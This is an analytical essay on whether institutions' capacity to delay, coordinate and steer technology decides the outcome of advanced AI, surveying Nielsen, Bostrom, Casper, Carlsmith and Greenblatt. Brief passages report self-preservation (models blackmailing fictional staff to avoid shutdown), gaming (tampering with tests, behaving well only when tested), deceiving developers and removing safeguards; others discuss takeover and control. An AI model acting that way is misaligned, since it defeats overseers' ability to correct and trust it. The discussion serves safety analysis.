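# Whether institutions' capacity to delay, coordinate and steer technology decides the outcome of advanced AI

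## What the claim says

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that equals or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Many researchers expect such systems to bring large benefits, and many of them also fear a catastrophe. They disagree about what will decide the outcome. Much of the technical writing is about whether engineers can make the systems do what people intend. Other writers focus on whether governments, companies and international bodies can notice a danger, decide on a response and carry it out. Nielsen (2024) states this idea most broadly in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. He considers the central problem of the century to be how civilization develops alongside its science and technology, with AI as one instance among others such as climate change and genetic engineering.

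Two claims often appear together in this literature. The *capacity claim* is that the outcome of advanced AI depends mainly on whether institutions can delay dangerous technology, agree on limits and choose which technologies come first. The *foundation claim* is that AI that reliably does what its overseers intend could supply the competence that institutions now lack. A person can hold either without the other. A historian might think that governments will decide the outcome but doubt that AI can make them more competent. An engineer might expect AI to transform public administration but think that the difficulty of controlling AI will decide the outcome before governments have had time to improve.

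### Terms

"Institution" here means any social structure that shapes behaviour, from norms and rituals to regulators and legislatures. Dafoe uses the word this way in *AI Governance*, a chapter of the Oxford handbook on the subject, following the economist Douglass North. The term covers a traffic safety agency, but also the taboo that has helped to prevent the use of nuclear weapons since 1945, which no office administers. Institutional capacity is people's ability to notice a danger, decide on a response and carry it out through such institutions.

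Delay means postponing the development or use of a technology. For example, if one country bans the export of advanced computer chips to a rival, the rival's AI developers might reach a given level of capability three years later than they otherwise would.

Coordination means that several parties act in their joint interest when acting separately would leave them all worse off. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states forgo nuclear weapons that they might want if their neighbours were building them. Such agreements usually need verification, which means checking that each party complies without relying on its word.

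Steering means influencing which technologies people develop, in what order and with what safeguards. One tool is an advance market commitment, in which governments or charities promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, such as a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor countries. The promise gives companies a reason to develop the product.

Aligned AI reliably pursues what its legitimate overseers intend. If a programmer tells a coding system to get a program through its tests, an aligned system repairs the program, while a misaligned one may tamper with the tests. The definition doesn't specify who the overseers are or whether their aims are good, so an aligned system in a badly run ministry will pursue that ministry's aims even if they are bad. It also doesn't specify how far people can check the system's work. Deference to AI means acting on an AI system's judgement without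 being able to check it fully. The foundation claim requires a fair amount of deference, because institutions would gain most from AI on work their own staff could not have done.

### Three readings of "decides"

The claim that institutional capacity decides the outcome could mean that capacity is necessary, so no future goes well without it. It could mean that capacity is sufficient, so every future with it goes well. Or it could mean that capacity explains more of the difference between good and bad futures than any other cause.

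An invented example shows the difference between being necessary, being sufficient and explaining why outcomes vary. In it, there are 100 equally likely futures. Researchers can solve alignment in time in 50 of them, institutions are capable in 90, the two facts are independent, and a future goes well exactly when both hold. Then 45 futures go well. Capacity is necessary by assumption, but it is not sufficient, since another 45 futures have capable institutions and go badly. It also explains only about 9 per cent of the variance in outcomes, while whether alignment is solvable explains about 82 per cent and the way the two combine explains the rest. Better institutions would change the outcome in only 5 of the 55 bad futures.

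If we swap the numbers, so that alignment is solvable in 90 futures and institutions are capable in 50, capacity now explains the 82 per cent, although the causal story is the same. If 5 of the futures with incapable institutions then turn out well by luck, capacity is no longer even necessary for a good outcome, but it still explains about 64 per cent.

The result depended on how much each cause varies from one future to the next. So an argument that bad institutions could ruin an otherwise good outcome supports the claim that good institutions are necessary, but by itself does little to show that institutions are the main cause. Showing that also requires knowing how uncertain their performance is compared with everything else. Most of the writers below argue for something like necessity, though some of their wording suggests a stronger claim.

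### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Bostrom (2005) gave an early and very abstract version of the coordination part of the idea in *What is a Singleton?*. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly and sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone found it in their interest to obey. On Bostrom's account, all of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which are costly to every side even when no war follows. The capable institution and the AI can therefore be the same thing, which is the extreme case of the foundation claim.

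When one state goes bad, other states can overtake it, its people can emigrate, and more successful societies remain as models for reform. Bostrom acknowledged that a bad singleton could not be corrected in these ways, because there would be no other societies outside it. He still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the historical growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to states and multinational bodies, but this is rather weak evidence because no society has yet taken the last step to a singleton.

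Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) made the case with much more heat. Moloch is his name for uncoordinated competition. Whoever sacrifices something valuable for an edge over rivals tends to win, the others have to copy the winner or drop out, and eventually everyone has given up the valuable thing and nobody is ahead. Alexander concludes that only a superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could end this for good, provided that it shared human values. He calls it a "Gardener over the entire universe". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that Alexander first describes a hard trade between tyranny and disorder and then picks a side, accepting a substantial risk of a Stalin in order to be rid of Moloch. (Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis, on which some technology brings catastrophe by default unless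 civilization leaves its loosely governed condition, invites a similar trade.)

Alexander's conclusion depends on facts that he does not establish. Carlsmith lists some of them: how uncompetitive decent behaviour is, how much coordination would arise by default among minds smarter than ours, and where the existing market economy would lead if left alone. A reply on the blog Nintil argues that Alexander seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and that niceness can win once the assumed selfishness drops from 100 per cent to 95. If that is even roughly right, ordinary institutions have some goodwill to build on, and a universal gardener is not the only alternative to ruin.

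In his chapter, Dafoe turns to particular agencies. He starts from externalities, the effects of one party's actions on others, and asks whether any existing body is fit to manage them. Such a body needs sufficient geographic reach, a mandate that covers the issue, legitimacy as a representative of the people affected, technical and organisational competence, and enough influence over material incentives to change behaviour. Existing institutions are fairly well suited to managing self-driving cars. Traffic safety agencies would have to learn to judge driving software in simulators and to plan for the hacking of a whole fleet at once, but most of their remit would still apply.

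Dafoe argues that adapting to a new problem is harder the further the problem lies from any competent and legitimate institution. Even a short distance can prevent adaptation. The means and the willingness existed to scan out-of-copyright books and offer them free at every local library, and no rival power stood in the way, but the United States Congress did not update copyright law to allow it. Dafoe expects the worst difficulty where AI affects the rivalry of great powers, because they have no authority above them to make and enforce rules. Institutional capacity is also not a single quantity that a society has more or less of, since competence and legitimacy can vary separately, as when a body has superb engineers but no mandate.

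Dafoe complicates the foundation claim by pointing out that corporations, armies and political parties are themselves powerful agents, which societies control only by patchwork means that periodically fail. An AI system that obeys an organisation doesn't settle who controls that organisation, and he expects the problems of controlling AI and controlling the organisations that use it to intertwine and compound.

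### Amodei and Watney

On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the question for a wide audience in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. He writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is unclear whether its systems "possess the maturity to wield it". He asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and working ten times as fast as everyone else. He says a security adviser would worry about five things: the newcomers' aims, their use by terrorists, their use by a dictator or a rogue company to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of very fast change.

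Only the worry about the newcomers' aims concerns alignment directly. Amodei argues that terrorism would remain a danger even if AI did what people want, because a disturbed person with no training could use it to gain the skills of an expert virologist. This is a good argument that alignment is not sufficient for a safe outcome, and it suggests that some form of institutional capacity is necessary. It does not show that institutions are the main cause, and Amodei does not say that they are. The first defence he proposes is better science for training AI systems, though he also says that he worries most about society-wide rules and the least responsible companies.

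He calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because if one company declined to build it, others soon would, and authoritarian states would carry on if the democracies stopped. He does think it feasible to deny those states chips and chip-making equipment for a few years and use the lead to develop the technology more carefully. Near the end he states the foundation claim as a hope that people could use AI they trust to anticipate and prevent the later problems, but he immediately adds that this is not guaranteed.

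Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, rated the essay's remedies above its warnings. Quartz pointed out that the essay also works as a positioning statement, since Amodei runs one of the companies competing for the money he describes as a trap. That interest is a reason to scrutinize his view that slowing down is impossible, although the soundness of his argument about rivals doesn't depend on who makes it. In a June 2026 follow-up, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained mainly that political institutions move too slowly, and compared them to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello.

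In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), Caleb Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, expects success to consist of many correct decisions by institutions that adjust as the facts change. He disputes that there is a solution in the usual sense. His title comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 considered how humanity might survive its own technology, rejected the available master plans and recommended a similar approach.

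Watney's main reason is that nobody knows today which technical rules will look sensible in a few years. For example, he reports that two or three years ago AI safety researchers favoured training models on alignment research so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is now that this research should be left out, because models can learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring the earlier practice would have locked in the mistake.

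He therefore wants institutions that are wise and capable. Wise institutions judge well under uncertainty and know how they might be wrong. Capable ones have the legal authority, flexible funding, technical staff and administrative skill to carry out their plans, and they avoid mistakes such as accidentally leaving a months-long loophole in the enforcement of chip export controls. Watney also thinks that failure in one area of policy can undo success in another. For example, uncertainty about antitrust law could stop AI companies from cooperating on safety. His claim is demanding because it makes many separate capacities necessary at once.

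Watney borrows an analogy from Nielsen to show that safety can come from outside the dangerous object. Societies became safer from fire mostly through building codes, better materials, alarms, insurance and professional fire brigades, and only slightly through safer matches. The comparison fits misuse and accidents, but it is weaker for a superintelligence that escapes control, because cities learned fire safety from many fires, and people survived each one to improve the codes. Watney recognizes that this learning took time and asks for ways to compress decades of trial and error into a few years, but his sequence of decisions still assumes that mistakes remain fixable. He also has a stake in the argument, since he uses the essay to recruit for the team he is building to fund this work.

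### Rival causes and the state of the technology

Four other causes compete with institutions for the explanation of how things turn out.

- **Difficulty of alignment.** If no feasible method makes very capable AI reliable, good administration can postpone the trouble but not remove it.
- **Speed of progress.** A legislature that could handle a change over twenty years may fail completely when the same change takes two.
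- **Balance of attack and defence.** Where a technology favours the attacker, as Amodei fears for some that AI could bring, a few misaligned or misused systems can do great harm even if well-behaved ones outnumber them.
- **Luck.** On at least two occasions in the nuclear era, Watney recalls, the whole system came down to the judgement of a single Soviet officer.

These causes partly overlap with institutions, since delay is an attempt to change the speed and steering is an attempt to change the balance. Luck complicates the view that the nuclear record is a success for institutions. In the decades after 1955, governments agreed to test bans, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a hotline between Moscow and Washington, but they also came close to disaster with most of these measures in place.

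In late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei. They also work alone for longer. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. In his January essay, Amodei cited a METR figure of about four hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks do not give reliable measurements above that length. Watney reports that researchers at the AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will begin improving itself in a continuing loop within one to two years.

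Models have not clearly become more reliable as they have become more capable. Amodei writes that in Anthropic's experiments, models have deceived their developers and blackmailed fictional employees to avoid a shutdown, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise that it was taking a test. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, so developers cannot yet show that a highly capable system is aligned in the sense the foundation claim requires.

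## Why aligned AI may not be enough without capable institutions

Suppose that developers solve this problem and can build very capable aligned AI. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argued that humanity would still be in serious danger, because such AI would greatly increase people's power to destroy as well as their power to do good. A later talk, Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), develops the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

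1. Deep understanding of nature serves good and harmful ends alike. Quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and it also underlies nuclear weapons.
2. Superintelligence would speed up the discovery of beneficial and harmful technologies. It might find within years some dangers that people would have needed centuries to find, and it would reduce the skill and money that someone needs to exploit them.
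3. Safeguards on one system do not bind the people who build another.
4. Defence against a new danger often requires coordinated change across a whole society, so it moves at the speed of institutions.
5. The danger therefore lies in the power that superintelligence confers, whether people wield it or machines that have escaped control do.

Nielsen supports the claim about safeguards with a 2023 experiment in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly released language model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology. The experiment showed that safeguards on an open model were cheap to remove, but not whether a model of that time knew enough to guide anyone through an attack. Nielsen also expects unrestricted systems for a more general reason. Understanding nature is a clear goal, and experiments can check progress towards it. But deciding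 which knowledge is too dangerous to give out requires people to agree, and armies, drug companies and advocates of open research will draw the line in different places.

The claim is weaker for the most advanced systems. If only three or four companies can afford to build these systems, and all keep them on their own computers, safeguards on those few systems cover most of the danger for a while. In a postscript of June 2025, Nielsen grants that the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive and assumes that cheap versions will become possible later. The length of that interval matters a great deal because institutions would have that long to prepare.

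Nielsen accepts that societies usually cope well by fixing problems as they appear. Existing institutions largely overcame the early problems of thousands of innovations for every case like asbestos or leaded petrol. But he worries that a technological jump could be too large for this approach. Even experts can fail to foresee a large jump. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, assured President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

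These steps alone do not imply a catastrophe. If every harmful discovery came with an affordable defence, slow institutions would allow a lot of damage, but civilization would survive. Nielsen must also assume that at least one discovery will be too cheap and too destructive for existing institutions to contain. He adapts this assumption from Bostrom, making it slightly more extreme.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

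Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck, since he sees little sign that careful policy prevented one.

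To illustrate, he imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very difficult to produce. If people could instead have made one from everyday materials, governments could not have removed those materials from circulation, nor kept the method secret for long, since other scientists would have rediscovered it. Only a tiny fraction of the world's population would want to destroy a city, but that is still a large number of people.

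The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define this condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
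- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold far below extinction because a disaster of that size could justify drastic measures.

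Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different responses.

| Type | What goes wrong | Illustration | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about | Nuclear weapons made from everyday materials | Policing that stops attacks before they happen, in every state |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use their destructive power | A nuclear war in which whoever strikes first survives | Global governance |
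| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the total is devastating | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, with regulation inside each state |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people use it because they wrongly expect the benefits to outweigh the costs | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution from whoever gets there first |

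A real case from 1954 resembles type 0 on a smaller scale. The designers of an American thermonuclear bomb predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had expected to be inert contributed to the reaction. Physicists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He expects little from restricting technology in general, since ending all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Holding back particularly dangerous lines of research can provide time, but it is not a permanent solution if destruction remains easier than defence.

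Changing motives also reduces the risk less than one might hope. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to carry out such attacks, would cut the type 1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, so a simplified calculation can assume that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on. A million willing attackers would be enough in six of these ranges. Halving the group removes only about 0.3 of a range, which lowers the risk by about 5 per cent. A thousand willing attackers would be enough in three ranges, so halving their number lowers the risk by about 10 per cent.

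That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes an extreme version of policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. Global governance would have to be strong enough to make every state take part and stop states from using such technologies against each other.

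These measures are dangerous too, as Bostrom acknowledges. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government that went bad would be as hard to correct as any other singleton. Harsh policing might radicalise people and so enlarge the group it targets. Bostrom doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks overall, but he argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because a surveillance system takes years to build and treaties can take decades, whereas the warning might come only hours or days ahead. The Cold War superpowers achieved only limited disarmament despite decades under a threat that both acknowledged.

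If Bostrom's hypothesis is true, a good outcome requires a narrow kind of institutional capacity. On his account, the world could be stable if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else, and the hypothesis does not require that power to be legitimate. Nielsen wants protection without having to trust any governing authority. He hopes, for example, that cryptography could let a company screen orders for dangerous material without learning anything else about its customers, but he admits that nobody yet knows how to build such a system for society as a whole.

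### Casper's two conditions

The AI researcher Stephen Casper reaches a similar conclusion in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He argues that alignment would be enough only if system-wide effects caused no catastrophe and the people who control the AI were reliably benevolent and responsible.

When many systems interact, they can produce effects that no owner intended, even if each system does what its owner wants. Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Aligning each trading program with its owner would not have prevented the crash.

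As for benevolent controllers, Casper expects that AI will spread as earlier technologies did. Once it has spread, he thinks it almost inevitable that some leading developers will be malicious or reckless. Bostrom's types suggest that even his two conditions are not quite enough. Leaders who wish nobody harm may still strike first because they fear that a rival will, and responsible scientists may misjudge a hidden risk. (Who commands aligned AI, and what that does to existing institutions, is a large question of its own.)

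Casper compares AI with nuclear technology. In his view, engineers have virtually solved "nuclear alignment", in that power stations reliably produce energy and weapons reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. People still live in permanent danger of nuclear war, and the reasons are institutional.

Nuclear warheads are a good example of a technology that is under technical control and still extremely dangerous. Technical control still matters, because treaties and hotlines would be much less useful if warheads sometimes launched themselves, and Casper himself says he is glad they don't. The AI systems that alignment researchers worry about could also form plans and resist attempts to dismantle them, which warheads cannot do. So the comparison supports the claim that alignment is insufficient, but it provides much less evidence about whether institutions or alignment will do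 more to decide the outcome.

Given the history of war and engineering disasters, Casper also considers it very unlikely that a future AI catastrophe will begin with people who were following the best safety practices of their day. This may not hold for AI whose developers do not know what adequate practices are.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, objected to this in the discussion of Casper's post. He doubted that many alignment researchers think their work is sufficient, since most of those he knows also talk about governance and competitive races. He also argued that alignment is still necessary, because without it people would have a recipe for making increasingly powerful systems that do not care whether humans live or die. Using the recipe would be profitable, and more people would get hold of it over time. The spread of AI, which Nielsen and Casper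 both use to argue that alignment is not enough, therefore also makes misaligned AI more dangerous.

Byrnes thinks that humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both work out adequate safety practices and make sure everyone follows them. He compares these practices to the most secure class of biological laboratory, which was worth inventing even though some scientists study dangerous viruses in less secure buildings. One group can improve the laboratories while another campaigns for their use and a third argues that some of the research should not happen.

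Casper answered that he does not oppose alignment solutions, but objects that the leading companies give alignment more attention than its usefulness warrants. He also said that existing methods are, more likely than not, already good enough for safety. Byrnes disagrees on this last point because he expects future AI to differ from current systems in ways that will make alignment much harder. The misbehaviour of models in Anthropic's experiments supports Byrnes's caution.

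The two kinds of work can compete for researchers, money and attention, even though a good outcome could require both. Byrnes guessed that 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, directed people towards each in about equal numbers, but he said he did not know the ratio. Neither he nor Casper measured how the field as a whole divides its effort.

Byrnes objects to Nielsen's view for a different reason, arguing that if one superintelligence ends up dominating the world, whether it is aligned matters more than anything else. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, as arm strength is for a swimmer, and that plenty of people will always be working on it. He adds that alignment work has probably brought such a takeover closer while making it less likely to happen. His reply may give the next researcher a reason to work on something else, but it doesn't answer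 Byrnes's point about the outcome. If one system controlled the world, capable human institutions would matter mainly for what they had done before it took over.

### Could an aligned superintelligence block the danger?

Some readers of Nielsen's essay replied that a superintelligence could recognise dangerous technologies in advance, so developers could instruct it not to develop anything that human institutions cannot handle. People have sometimes shown such foresight. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before the discovery of fission. More recently, scientists working towards a form of artificial life publicly abandoned the work after studying what it might do to the biosphere, before anyone had built it.

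A superintelligence might have far more foresight than people do, and that would help. But instructions bind only the AI systems that receive them. If a rival builds a system without them, the first system can warn people about the danger, but institutions still have to decide what to do and carry it out. They could let the first system prevent the rival from building anything dangerous, but that would amount to giving it the policing and global governance powers that Bostrom describes. One reader observed that existing governments would resist an AI that displaced them.

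Relying on aligned AI to restrict dangerous technology also raises the question of who decides on the restriction. If a government decides that it needs a dangerous weapon before its enemies get one, a system that refuses to help is no longer aligned with that government, and one that obeys does not block the technology. This approach therefore works best if the overseers are already wise enough to want the restriction and secure enough to keep it, which means the institutional problem has to be solved earlier. The more optimistic idea that much smarter systems would solve humanity's coordination problems depends on when such systems arrive and whether people can trust them.

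### Do cheap, civilization-ending technologies exist?

Nielsen's argument is weakest on how likely a vulnerable world is. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts Bostrom's view with what Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that any technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life but has since changed his mind. An acquaintance he greatly respects considers a vulnerable world extremely unlikely, and Nielsen concedes that neither can prove the other wrong.

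One reason for doubt is that if ruin were easy, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen answers that nature tries out only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, whereas someone who understands a subject can search it deliberately. He invents a planet where fire is unknown because the atmosphere smothers it, but whose sands consist of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would think a world-consuming fire absurd until they had learned enough chemistry to start one. (Magnesium burns hot enough to draw oxygen out of carbon dioxide.)

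Another reason is the intuition that great destruction should require great effort. Nielsen's counterexample is ordinary fire, which one person can start at no cost. According to an estimate he cites, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

These examples show that a vulnerable world is possible and that its inhabitants might not suspect it, but not that it is likely. Fire may even count against Nielsen, since societies have lived with it for millennia at a cost of about 2 per cent of output. Bostrom more carefully treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He thinks the case for stronger policing and global governance grows roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

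By 2026 Nielsen thought it was better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He believes bioengineering is now bringing world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups. The danger also depends on how people have protected themselves. A disease that could devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune.

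This version is easier to defend because it doesn't require any single technology that ends civilization. If vulnerability is a matter of degree, better institutions reduce the danger at every level, but it no longer follows that the world needs measures as extreme as universal surveillance.

### Does alignment work speed up the danger?

Nielsen goes further, writing that many of the people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or a similarly bad outcome more likely, though he desperately hopes to be wrong. He argues that alignment makes AI more useful and more acceptable to customers and governments, which attracts money and brings dangerous capabilities sooner, while the protections that companies have little incentive to supply fall behind.

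The main example in Nielsen's postscript is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano began developing RLHF in the mid-2010s as a step towards aligning more capable systems. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive, but RLHF made ChatGPT much more polite. ChatGPT became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history and helped start an extremely well-funded race.

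Christiano defended the work on RLHF in a 2023 essay that Nielsen cites and finds thoughtful but unconvincing. Christiano argued that researchers could hardly study the harder problems of alignment before putting the basic solution into practice, and that several more ambitious methods use the same components. He also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF or something similar anyway once it became commercially important. He thought holding it back would have left people unaware of how capable the models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. He preferred having expensive training runs early to a sudden increase in spending near the point of danger.

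If others would soon have developed RLHF, as this defence holds, then its safety benefits would also have arrived without Christiano. He answers that an early start gave researchers more time to work on what comes next. This is reasonable, but it means that both the benefit and the harm consist in the same events happening sooner.

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A critic replied that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano attributed more of that success to ChatGPT's ease of use and to the public not knowing how good the models had already become. He eventually estimated that ChatGPT's release sped up powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. These are all guesses,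 and Christiano was judging his own work, but even the critic's estimate is only a few months.

If each extra year of preparation lowered the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points (an invented figure), losing 4 weeks would raise it by about 0.15 points, and losing 16 weeks by about 0.6. RLHF would have been worthwhile if it reduced other risks by more than that, which is quite possible if it made later alignment research easier. But Nielsen's claim concerns alignment work as a whole. If nobody had made AI systems reliable enough to sell, the race might have started years later, and the same calculation would give a much larger increase in risk. Nielsen does not estimate that delay, so his claim that alignment work has done net harm remains unproven.

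The commercial argument is also stronger for some kinds of alignment research than for others. Christiano himself denied that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure. Companies will pay to stop a chatbot from insulting customers because customers notice the insults. Customers are much less likely to notice a model that behaves well only during testing. Research on such hidden failures adds less to sales and may well be underfunded, which by Nielsen's own argument is a good reason to do it.

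## How much of the risk institutions can account for

Nielsen and Casper give good reasons to think that aligned AI would leave the world in danger if institutions stayed weak. They say much less about how much safer capable institutions would make it. To estimate that, we first need to separate the parts of the problem that people can influence from the parts they can't.

Carlsmith makes this separation in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. He calls the technical facts about alignment the "problem profile". One such fact is which kinds of training lead a model to scheme against its developers. Another is how far a developer falls behind its competitors if it keeps its models' reasoning readable. People can discover these facts but can't change them. The "competence profile" is how well civilization responds to them, and it is at least partly up to people. The risk of failure depends on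 both:

risk = the sum, over all possible problem profiles, of (probability of the profile × probability of failure on that profile)

Better institutions can lower the probability of failure on each profile, but they have no effect on which profile is the real one.

### Staying within a safe range

Carlsmith compares an AI developer's capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, with its safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The developer avoids losing control as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Three "security factors" determine whether it does. Safety progress widens the range, for example through better ways to shape a model's motives. Risk evaluation identifies where the range ends. Capability restraint is the ability to stop at that point or switch to a safer line of development.

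Suppose a developer can handle systems up to level 10 on some scale of capability, and its next model will reach level 12. If research raises the limit to 13 before the model is ready, there is no problem. Otherwise the developer has to find out that its limit is 10 and hold the model back. It may go ahead in good faith because its tests wrongly put the limit at 14, or go ahead despite accurate tests because a rival is about to release an equally powerful model.

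Carlsmith illustrates this with an expedition into a dark cave, where parts of the rock are coated in toxic slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a torch, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the slime has melted. If several expeditions share the cave, one careless expedition can poison everyone.

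Capability restraint depends on institutions more than the other factors do. Carlsmith divides it into the caution of individual developers, coordination among them, and enforcement against those who would otherwise go ahead. A careful company can control only its own caution, and even that may weaken if it expects a less careful rival to take the lead. Coordination and enforcement require agreements, regulators and ways to monitor developers.

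Evaluating the risks is partly a scientific problem, since nobody yet knows how to measure all the dangers. It also depends on institutions, because developers hold most of the evidence and outsiders can check it only if a law or contract gives them access. Even a correct warning achieves nothing unless someone has the authority to act on it.

Safety progress depends least on institutions, because a small team can discover a better training method and publish it. But Carlsmith also uses the term for measures that make the outside world harder for a rogue AI to attack, such as better computer security and faster detection of new diseases. Those measures require many governments and companies to make changes.

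He puts the general quality of a society's institutions in a separate category, "backdrop capacity", along with its wealth, health and wisdom. He thinks this background influences all three factors, but so diffusely that people working on AI safety probably shouldn't concentrate on it. If he is right, the capacity claim is more plausible for a few specific abilities, such as inspecting a data centre or halting a training run, than for good government in general. A country could have excellent schools and courts but nobody who can judge whether a new model is safe.

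Carlsmith designed the model for the danger that AI systems escape human control. He says it could extend to other risks that grow with capability, but it doesn't by itself cover Nielsen's worry about a world where weapons are cheap and AI is obedient. Institutions probably account for a larger share of the total danger than of the part Carlsmith analyses. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith notes that he works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

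### Greenblatt's estimates

Carlsmith's model doesn't include numbers. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how the risk of an AI takeover varies with political will, meaning the cost and delay that decision-makers will accept for safety. He described five situations, several of which end in a handoff, when people give most decisions about further AI development to AI systems.

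| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and let capabilities grow slowly |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety while the lead lasts |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then make a fast and possibly "janky" handoff |
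| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Very little | Use limited computing power to reduce risk, obtain useful research from AI and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. If both figures were right, strong and willing institutions would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that exists without them. (The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, also has a "Plan A", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list and not a prediction.)

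These are one researcher's judgements, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. The 68-point gap may also reflect more than political will. For example, if AI progress is slow, governments will have more time to negotiate something like Plan A, and engineers will have more time to solve alignment whether or not the governments succeed. The risk would then be lower in worlds with Plan A partly because progress was slow. Political will is also only one part of capacity, since a government might want a safe ten-year programme but lack the inspectors to run it.

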